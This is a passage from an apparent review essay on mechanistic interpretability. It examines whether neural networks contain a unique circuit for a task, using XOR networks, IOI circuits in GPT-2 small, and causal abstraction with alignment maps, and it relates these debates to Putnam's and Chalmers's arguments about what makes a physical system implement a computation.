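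**Recurrence across systems** is what Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis predicts for separately trained networks. Jade is the standard example of how apparent recurrence can mislead. Rumana cites Kim's argument that jadeite and nephrite are both called jade, and resist deformation and scatter green light in similar ways, but are different materials with different causal powers, so what holds for one need not hold for the other. Similarly, two networks could both fit the description "removes the repeated name" but do it through different mechanisms. A failure to recur is also ambiguous, because a network might have a definite division of labour that arose by accident in training and exists nowhere else.

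## Whether one network contains only one circuit for a task

Researchers have searched toy networks and small language models for different circuits that do the same task equally well, and they usually find some. Whether this counts against natural subtasks depends on how the circuits relate to each other, which is easiest to see in a function small enough to work out by hand.

### Two procedures for XOR

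XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One procedure computes "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", then answers 1 if the first holds and the second does not. Another procedure computes "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then answers 1 if either holds.

| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* without *b* | *b* without *a* | XOR |
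|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These procedures always give the same outputs, but their subtasks differ. When both inputs are 1, "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*" are both 1, while "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*" are both 0. An engineer with access to the wiring could also tell the procedures apart by intervening. In a machine that computes "*a* and *b*", forcing that value from 1 to 0 in this case would change the answer from 0 to 1. A machine built the other way would not compute that value, so the engineer could not change it.

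Every wire in a digital circuit carries a 0 or a 1, but a neuron's activity can take any value. Researchers therefore have to decide which levels of activity count as 0 and which as 1 before they can ask which logic gates a network contains.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed XOR perfectly. The researchers ran every possible subgraph of this network with everything else deleted, and 85 of them still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed, layer by layer, every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activity. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

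Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of a single circuit in another of their XOR networks. One of its neurons computes "not both" with a cutoff at −0.003 and "neither" with a cutoff at 0.321. A neighbouring neuron also fits both descriptions, and half of the 24 readings swap the labels that the other half give the two neurons. The two cutoffs imply that the first neuron has at least three levels of activity, for no inputs, one input or two inputs at 1. A two-valued gate has to merge two of those levels. If researchers allowed three values, they could say that the neuron counts the ones, and the 24 readings would no longer differ about it. At least some of the multiplicity therefore comes from the explainer's use of two-valued gates.

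The number of circuits also needs careful interpretation, because an exhaustive search counts a circuit with a spare connection separately from the same circuit without it. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as conflicting if they put the same algorithm in different places. By that standard, an account of how the left kidney removes waste would conflict with the same account of the right kidney. However, choosing the sparsest circuit does not solve the problem of multiple explanations. In the researchers' experiments, simplicity did not single out one candidate, and they question why an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it involves one more node.

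The networks that had any explanation all had more than one, and the median number rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. These figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the numbers fell, as they had expected, since a network with more to do has less spare capacity. The numbers kept falling up to four gates, after which the changes were not statistically significant. Language models are much larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but they also perform many more tasks, which suggests fewer, so we can't predict from these results what to expect in GPT-2 small.

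Incomplete training does not seem to explain the result, because networks trained to a much lower error still had several explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. A working circuit with a consistent interpretation is therefore not enough to show that training divided the task into subtasks.

### Two IOI circuits with little in common

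An exhaustive search of GPT-2 small is impossible, so Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits directly. They started from DiscoGP, a mask-learning method. Yu, Niu and colleagues introduced it in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) because circuits found by patching often performed close to chance when run alone. DiscoGP sets every connection outside the circuit to zero. It rewards a circuit for doing the task, being small, and being complete, meaning that the rest of the network should fail at the task without it.

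After finding one circuit, *R*, Chen and colleagues searched again with an added penalty for reusing its connections:

overlap penalty = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ σ(*l*ₑ), summed over every connection *e* in *R*

Here |*E*| is the number of connections in the network, *l*ₑ is a value that the search adjusts for connection *e*, and σ converts *l*ₑ to a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means a stronger preference for keeping the connection. The search minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the terms for task performance, size and completeness.

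For IOI, this produced two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections found in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. On eight other task sets, mostly tests of English grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent, and their accuracy ranged from 91.3 to 100 per cent.

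Chen and colleagues describe 4.1 per cent as close to what chance would produce. GPT-2 small has about 32,491 connections, so two random selections of these sizes would share

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 connections,

which is an overlap of 46 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 46), or 1.9 per cent. The two circuits therefore share about twice as many connections as chance predicts, even though the search penalised every one of them. Random selections of this size would rarely share more than 60. Truly random selections are not an ideal comparison, because a working circuit has to connect the input to the output, and that alone may raise the overlap.

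Without the penalty, the search finds circuits that differ greatly but still overlap far more than chance predicts. When Chen and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI with different discovery seeds, the first two circuits had 897 and 971 connections and shared 292, compared with about 27 expected by chance. The shared connections made up 18.5 per cent of all the distinct connections in the two circuits.

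Counting components instead of connections gives a much higher overlap, 64.2 per cent for the penalised pair. Much of that overlap would be expected by chance, since each circuit uses roughly 70 per cent of all the components, and random selections that large would overlap by about 54 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components.

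They then repeated the penalised search until they had twenty IOI circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent. Together these used 7,382 connections, more than a fifth of the network, and only 11 connections appeared in all twenty. The researchers take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But these 11 connections may be a small core. A random connection would have about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in any one circuit, and practically no chance of appearing in all twenty. The intersection had also fallen to 11 by the sixteenth circuit and did not shrink further.

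### A circuit of three connections

Chen and colleagues tested that possibility and found that the 11 connections on their own chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. Three of those connections reached 86.7 per cent with everything else in GPT-2 small set to zero. These three form a single path from the input to the first MLP block, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output.

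Head 10.7 is surprising to find there. It is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that these heads normally hurt performance by making "Mary" less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes the head's role as suppressing a token that the network already predicts. These descriptions don't explain how the head can get IOI right by itself.

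One plausible explanation is that the three connections supply the information that the head copies, but not the information that determines where it attends. With those missing inputs set to zero, the head would presumably attend equally to every earlier token and lower each name's score in proportion to how often the name appears. Because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, "Mary" would then score higher. This would be a real way of doing IOI, but the head does not normally work like that. Wang and colleagues had already seen 10.7 change from harmful to helpful when they disabled the main Name Movers. A test of sufficiency measures only what a component can do alone, not what it does when the whole network is running normally.

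To test whether the three connections were necessary, Chen and colleagues removed them from the otherwise intact network. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So no single connection is necessary, but GPT-2 small performs poorly without at least two of the three. These results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the network relies on the path itself. Cutting a path in one place already breaks it, so the extra damage from a second cut must come from something else these connections do.

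Removing all three connections from the IOI circuits found earlier left those circuits with an average accuracy of 52.3 per cent, and new searches that could not use the three never produced a circuit above 80 per cent. But Chen and colleagues found accurate circuits without them when they split the task into two sentence patterns. The answer is always the name mentioned first in one pattern, as in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", and always the name mentioned second in the other. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only when IOI is treated as one task. However, splitting the task also makes it easier, because a circuit for either pattern could choose a name by its position without detecting that a name had occurred twice. The circuits for the separate patterns may therefore perform different tasks from full IOI, and question-relativity would be enough to explain them.

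### The argument from superposition

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect different circuits for the same task. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more things than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions in a shared space. If the connections' contributions add up in that space, very different sets of connections may produce nearly the same total.

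The argument runs as follows:

1. For each connection, list its effect on every output number for every prompt. If there are *D* such numbers in all, each connection has a list of *D* effects, and a circuit's total effect is roughly the sum of the lists of its connections.
2. Divide the possible totals into cells of width δ. If every circuit has *s* connections and no single effect is larger than *B*, there are at most about (2*sB*/δ + 1)^*D* cells.
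3. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their totals differ by at most δ. If there are enough circuits in a cell, some pair in it will have few connections in common.
4. Suppose the network prefers its answer to every alternative by a margin of at least γ. Then a circuit whose logits all stay within γ/2 of the full network's will give the same answer.

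The assumption that effects add up is a strong one for circuits that remove about 96 per cent of a network's connections. The proof also has a gap between its last two steps. Counting cells shows that two circuits agree with each other, but they could agree because both are useless. The conclusion also requires both circuits to stay close to the full network, which Chen and colleagues assume rather than derive. The proof makes it plausible that circuits have near-duplicates with little overlap, but it doesn't guarantee that a faithful circuit has one.

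The counting condition is also harder to satisfy than it may look. The proof treats GPT-2 small as having 156 removable connections, one for each attention head and MLP block, so there are fewer than 10⁴⁶ circuits of any given size. Ten cells for each of just 50 output numbers give 10⁵⁰ combined cells, which is more than the number of circuits. The finer graph in the experiments allows vastly more circuits, but each additional prompt or output number that a circuit has to match still multiplies the number of cells.

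If this argument is right, a more demanding test should leave fewer rival circuits, and an experiment by Chen and colleagues fits that prediction. They ran Edge Pruning on IOI with different discovery seeds. When the search rewarded circuits only for choosing the right name, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4 per cent. When it rewarded them for matching GPT-2 small's probabilities across the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. Perhaps many of the rival circuits reproduce the network's choice of name but little else about its behaviour.

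### Groups of neurons that tip the answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives within a much smaller set. He used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering "Scar" requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, he selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activity with the values they take when the model answers "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

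Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. For many questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was true for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group could change in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

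These alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by how far the right answer's logit was above the intermediate answer's. Separate subsets that worked were found for 13 of the 15 questions with a gap below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 questions with a gap of 4 or more. He calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cutoff after seeing the Qwen results and the two groups contain different questions.

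Simple addition could account for much of the pattern. Yavuz found that a subset's effect was close to a scaled-down sum of its neurons' separate effects. If 12 neurons each reduce the gap by 1 and the gap is 2.5, any three of them will change the answer, so the 12 contain four separate groups that work. If the gap is 6.5 and each neuron's effect stays the same, it takes seven neurons to change the answer, and any two groups of seven drawn from the 12 must share at least two.

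Disjoint groups of this kind are not rival mechanisms, any more than two different majorities of a committee are. They also show less than a circuit does, because a group that can push the model towards "Simba" may not be able to work out the answer. Yavuz similarly warns that the minimal groups depend on which 12 neurons he started with and "are not the model's circuit".

### From several sufficient circuits to no natural one

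Several circuits can each be sufficient for a task without conflicting, as in the kidney example. Suppose a device has one input and two internal switches, *u* and *v*. Both switches copy the input, and the output is on if either switch is on. The paths through *u* and *v* are each sufficient circuits, and neither is simpler than the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a minimal example with the same kind of symmetry to show that preferring small explanations is not always enough to choose between such circuits.

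Further experiments can still establish how the device works. With the input off, turning on *u* by hand turns on the output, and so does turning on *v*. An explanation that mentions only one switch fails to predict one of these results. The remaining explanation is that there are two copies and either is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions as the main remedy. If several explanations still remain, it recommends that researchers report all of them.

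Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are more than backups because they are already active when the network runs normally, whereas backup heads take over when another component fails. The circuits' connections do carry values during normal operation, but running a circuit in isolation cannot show that those values determine the network's answer.

Their own completeness results suggest that the two IOI circuits are not independent. Removing the 1,158-connection circuit from GPT-2 small reduced accuracy to 46.2 per cent, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the circuits were independent, the remaining one should have kept working. Perhaps both depend on the 96 connections they share, or perhaps the larger circuit works only when the network's other connections are set to zero. Setting 1,158 connections to zero may also have disrupted the network in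 ways that have little to do with IOI. On any of these explanations, it would be misleading to say that GPT-2 small contains two separate mechanisms for the task.

Setting components to zero is a more general problem because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Yavuz found an example in Qwen3-0.6B, which he asked to pick the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but replacing their activity with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level whatever the question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relied on, with no sign that it removed anything about the particular country.

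Zeroing the heads outside a circuit can also make the circuit look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in Llama-3B by keeping one set and zeroing all the other heads. On several languages, the most accurate set consisted of heads with importance scores near zero. Removing those heads from the full model did much less damage than removing the heads in the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the heads outside the set removed interference.

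There is still a reasonable case for running circuits alone. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that patching and averaging remove only the information that varies between prompts. A circuit tested this way may depend heavily on parts of the network that the explanation omits, which is why Yu and colleagues objected to such tests. But silencing the rest of the network tests what the circuit could do in a network that does not normally exist. Patching comes closer to testing what the network does, though it leaves more of the work unexplained.

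The search can also produce unusual solutions. Adjusting more than 32,000 masks until a subgraph gives the right answers is a kind of training, and it may build a procedure out of parts that the network uses for other things. The three-connection circuit could be an example. High scores do not rule this out. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a finding by Hsia and colleagues that researchers can inflate measures of sufficiency and comprehensiveness without changing the predictions or the explanations. The overlap penalty increases the risk by steering each new search away from the connections that earlier searches preferred. *MechRL*, which used no such penalty, reports that its agent recovered the familiar components of every behaviour it was trained on. That agreement is some evidence that certain parts matter more than others, but it is less convincing because the familiar components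 came from similar tasks and prompts.

A useful check would be to run the same search on a network with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such comparisons for neural networks, and takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. If training masks on a randomised GPT-2 small also produced accurate IOI circuits, then finding two such circuits in the trained network would be weak evidence about how that network is organised.

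The results are strong evidence against calling any sufficient subgraph "the" circuit for a task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues find interchangeable circuits even when they change only the inputs. The results are weaker evidence against natural subtasks, because different connections may still carry out the same steps. To show a real conflict, researchers would need two accounts that assign different subtasks to the network and that both correctly predict the effect of changing the proposed intermediate values while the rest of the network keeps running. Méloux and colleagues tried a test of this kind on their XOR network, and more than one algorithm passed.

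## Whether any algorithm can be read into any network

Researchers can also start with an algorithm for a task and search the network for its intermediate values. When they find a candidate, they change it while the rest of the network keeps running, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. This avoids the main weakness of testing circuits in isolation. But researchers have to choose which of the network's internal numbers stand for which value in the algorithm, and if they can choose freely enough, almost any algorithm will pass this test.

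### Swapping one value between two inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the strategy with a puzzle that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation holds in both, so the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this has three steps:

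1. Set *P* to "same" if the first two objects match, and to "different" if they don't.
2. Set *Q* in the same way for the last two objects.
3. Answer yes if *P* and *Q* agree, and no otherwise.

To test whether a network works like this, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replace the value of *P* in the base run with its value from the source run.

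| Run | First pair | Second pair | *P* | *Q* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | square, square | circle, star | same | different | no |
| Source | square, circle | star, star | different | same | no |
| Base with *P* from the source | square, square | circle, star | different | different | yes |

The algorithm predicts yes after the swap, although the right answer to each input was no. Copying the source's answer into the base run would therefore fail the test.

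Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which it is easy to see what to swap. Each object is a number, and two neurons compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero if the first two objects match, and otherwise one is positive. Together the two encode *P*, so the researcher copies both.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Rumana's mapping between task and mechanism had a similar form, but causal abstraction also covers the effects of interventions. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*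 (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a high score means the network faithfully implements the hypothesized algorithm.

Trained networks rarely keep *P* in neurons of its own. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function φ that re-expresses the network's internal state in new coordinates, some of which they assign to *P*. They make the swap in those coordinates and translate back:

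new state = φ⁻¹(φ(base state), with the coordinates for *P* taken from φ(source state))

The standard way to find φ is distributed alignment search. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the search keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and trains only the map, until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The map is usually a rotation, which changes the axes but not the distances between states. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs puzzle, no set of neurons corresponded to *P*, but a rotation was enough to reveal it.

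### The rock and the wall

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B. Outside influences keep altering the rock, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. Call its states in seven successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇, and define two broader states:

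*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

Over those seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the machine goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the structure of the program.

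Some critics object that *a* and *b* are unnatural states, but Chalmers doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support this objection. He objected instead that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there, and it would need the right transitions for states that never came up. Putnam's mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done if a lorry had driven past at 12:03. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker result, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one run. This reply has less force for neural networks, because researchers can rerun them with a changed value and see what happens.

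Chalmers found that counterfactuals alone were not enough. Suppose a device that always outputs zero also has a recorder, which enters a new state for every sequence of inputs, and a dial that stays where it is set. Each recorder state corresponds to one input history, so a mapping can assign it whatever state any other machine would be in after the same inputs. The device then implements a program that tests whether each input is prime and outputs zero regardless. Chalmers called this result "quite counterintuitive". To avoid it, he turned to machines whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system that can vary independently of the others.

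Searle expected that a stricter, causal definition of computation could rule out the claim that a wall runs the word processor WordStar, but he thought this would not answer his main objection. He argued that something counts as a symbol only relative to an observer who treats it as one, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it.

### A theorem about alignment maps

Interchange interventions test counterfactuals directly, so they seem to meet Chalmers's demand. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that they are still too easy to pass if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

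- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal state that would lead to it.
- The network is big enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

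Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps of the same kind.

In their proof, Sutter and colleagues construct the map so that each internal state has its own number on every coordinate, which is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, usually in a combination that no single input would produce. The construction so far leaves open which internal state such a combination should translate back to, so they choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map is in effect a lookup table for the results of swaps, and the network contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to produce each output.

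This is close to Chalmers's device with a recorder. Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to this older debate and describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Chalmers's remedy isn't available here because the alignment map removes the requirement that separate variables occupy separate parts of the system. Researchers had good reason to drop that requirement, since trained networks spread information across many neurons.

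### Near-perfect scores in untrained networks

A map that exists in principle may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with small networks for the two-pairs puzzle and compared rotation-like linear maps with non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks. With linear maps, scores for the three-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that *P* and *Q* are no longer easy to find there. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network stores these values would therefore depend on the map.

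The exception was an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged and does everything else in a single step. It scored about 50 per cent with every map, which is no better than guessing. The non-linear map could fit more than 99 per cent of 1,000 training swaps but never more than 55 per cent of 1.28 million, apparently because it lacked the capacity for so large a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues' remark that the maps proved strikingly difficult to find is true of this algorithm but not of the others.

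The researchers then tested IOI on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for IOI has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models with random parameters. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learn IOI.

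These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that do the task. The theorem needs this restriction because swapping a value between an input and itself changes nothing, so a network that gets the input wrong will also fail that swap. Tests on pairs of different prompts don't include this case. In an untrained model, then, the trained map must account for most of the result.

So if every algorithm for a task can pass the test, a high score does not show that the network's own organisation favours one of them. The theorem shows that this test cannot distinguish between the candidates when all maps are allowed. A better test might distinguish between them, so the theorem does not establish indeterminacy.

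### Restricting the map to linear functions

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction has some basis in how transformers work, because attention heads and MLP blocks start by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. They can therefore read a value that lies along a single direction in one step. If only an eight-layer network can recover a value, it is much less clear that any later component could use it.

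A network can also fail a linear test. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carried digit in two versions of a language model doing four-digit addition. It trained a rotation for each version and tested it with swaps on 64 new pairs of problems. The swaps produced the predicted sum in only 1.6 per cent of cases for one version and 12.5 per cent for the other.

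But some networks seem to use non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. They knew of no pretrained language model with a non-linear causal variable, though perhaps partly because researchers have mostly looked for linear ones. A rule that admits only linear maps would miss such codes.

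Linear maps can also make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, asked whether the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In English it does not. They imagine a language model with an added neuron that encodes the subject's gender but connects to nothing later, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A linear map can have a coordinate that runs diagonally between this idle neuron and a direction that controls the verb. Swapping that coordinate's value between sentences whose subjects differ in gender then changes the verb, so the model appears to have a rule that produces phrases like "the woman are".

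Real models already contain some directions that register one thing and others that control another, so no neuron needs to be added. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear map can join two such directions if the inputs are well enough separated, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions. They then used trained maps to find the false gender rule in Pythia-1B, and the maps also worked on sentences outside the training set.

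Their other example is less obviously absurd. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a natural guess is that it computes whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues also allowed the map to stretch and skew just two of its coordinates after the rotation, the swaps began to work. This is a clear case of method-relativity, because the network was the same in both tests and whether it counted as "carrying the one" depended on a small change in the maps the researchers allowed.

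The researchers could still tell which result to trust. Along one direction, problems with a carry were clearly separated from those without, but moving along it did not change the answer. Moving in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten, but the two sets of problems did not differ there. For a rule that English does have, that a plural subject takes a plural verb, the same direction both separated the cases and changed the answer. Removing the two suspicious dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the network may have compensated, as the backup heads do in IOI, so this does not prove that the dimensions are unused. Perhaps most tellingly, the same kind of map could tie the carry to changes in the answer other than ten, which have nothing to do with carrying.

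### Simpler maps and new inputs

Another proposal is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. The training history of Pythia-410M gives this some support. The model starts to learn IOI at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even at the start, while one-layer and two-layer maps reached perfect scores only later, and linear maps came close only in the finished model. The same maps were available at every step, so the drop in the complexity needed for a high score reflects a change in the network.

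Deciding how simple a map has to be is much harder. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older dispute about probes, small models trained to predict a property from a network's internal values. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property itself, so researchers proposed various penalties for complexity, but they didn't settle on one. Nothing in Pythia determines how many points of accuracy justify an extra layer in the map. The measure of complexity is also a choice, since a function that takes eight layers in one kind of network may take two in another. Goodman's "grue" raises a similar difficulty, because it looks more complicated than "green" only to someone who starts with "green" and "blue".

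*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests safeguards that do not require a penalty for complexity. Testers can map each variable to a separate part of the system, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and change several variables at once to expose interactions. According to the paper, these measures reduce but do not remove the problem of contrived maps.

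Testing the map on new inputs looks more promising. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test prompts were different but used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia-410M on names that were not used to train the map, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, even with complex maps. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The test clearly distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, without any limit on the map's form.

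This finding also agrees with earlier evidence about IOI. The swapped value is equivalent to the position of the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small mainly pass on that position. They used patching rather than a trained map, so the two findings are less likely to share an error, although the findings come from different models.

Inputs can be new in more ways than containing new names, and the false gender rule shows that a map can work on unseen sentences without describing anything the network does. A researcher has to decide how much the test inputs should differ from the training examples. Some choices suit a given purpose better than others, but once the researcher has chosen, whether the map passes depends on the network.

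### Which maps should count

Geiger and colleagues build this choice into their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. They show why the choice matters with a variation on the two-pairs puzzle. One part of their alternative circuit checks whether the first two objects match, but no other part uses the result. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part compares the last two objects, but an observer can work out whether they match from those two results. For instance, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too.

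With a suitable map, this circuit passes every causal test for the three-step algorithm. But to set *P* by hand, the experimenter now has to do more than change a value: they have to replace the part that computes the answer with a different function that uses only the last two objects. This kind of intervention seems to install the algorithm instead of revealing it.

Geiger and colleagues are more permissive. They argue that if a causal explanation is meant to predict what would happen under various changes, the map yields correct predictions for all the relevant changes, and they are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know how a network will behave on inputs they haven't tried, after further training, or on a task that nobody has defined precisely. A child who has learned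 the three-step algorithm with shapes and faces should be able to apply it to arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. An explanation that depends on a contrived map gives no reason to expect the network to generalize in this way.

The right restrictions on maps may therefore differ between kinds of system and kinds of task, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about implementation are closely connected to explanatory aims. Their conclusion sounds like Searle's, but they give the network a larger role than he would. They expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour when its values are held in "vehicles native to how the system works". Which vehicles are native is presumably a fact about the system, regardless of what the researcher hopes to explain.

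The checks on Llama's carry were meant to establish a fact of this kind by testing whether the network uses the dimensions that the map picks out. They still lack a firm foundation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a feature a parasite when it joins two causally independent directions, but they define independence only informally. For two directions to be independent, moving along one must not affect how the other controls the network's output, and the two must track unrelated features of the training data. In the gender example, judging the second condition depends on knowing English grammar. For a task that nobody understands as well as grammar or addition, researchers would have to rely much more on evidence from inside the network.

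## How far the circuit depends on the analyst's settings

If a network's organisation favours one decomposition of a task, competent analysts who choose different settings should still find roughly the same one. Researchers can test this by varying the method while holding the network and the task fixed, although it is sometimes hard to say whether a choice belongs to the task or the method.

### One circuit with many scores

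In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders kept the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found and changed only the test. Wang and colleagues got a score of 87 per cent by replacing the output of whole heads, at particular token positions, with averages over contrasting prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name by a wider margin than the full network's did. Scores generally fell when they used values from single contrasting prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position.

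The circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the network's. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 per cent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 150 per cent, which average 112.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave substantially higher scores. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

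Miller and colleagues tested whether the choice of ablation affects circuit finding, using a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One edge in the transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero removes the positions and breaks the program, but patching it with its value from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching. Conmy and colleagues had graded search methods that used patching against the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded against the patching circuit instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

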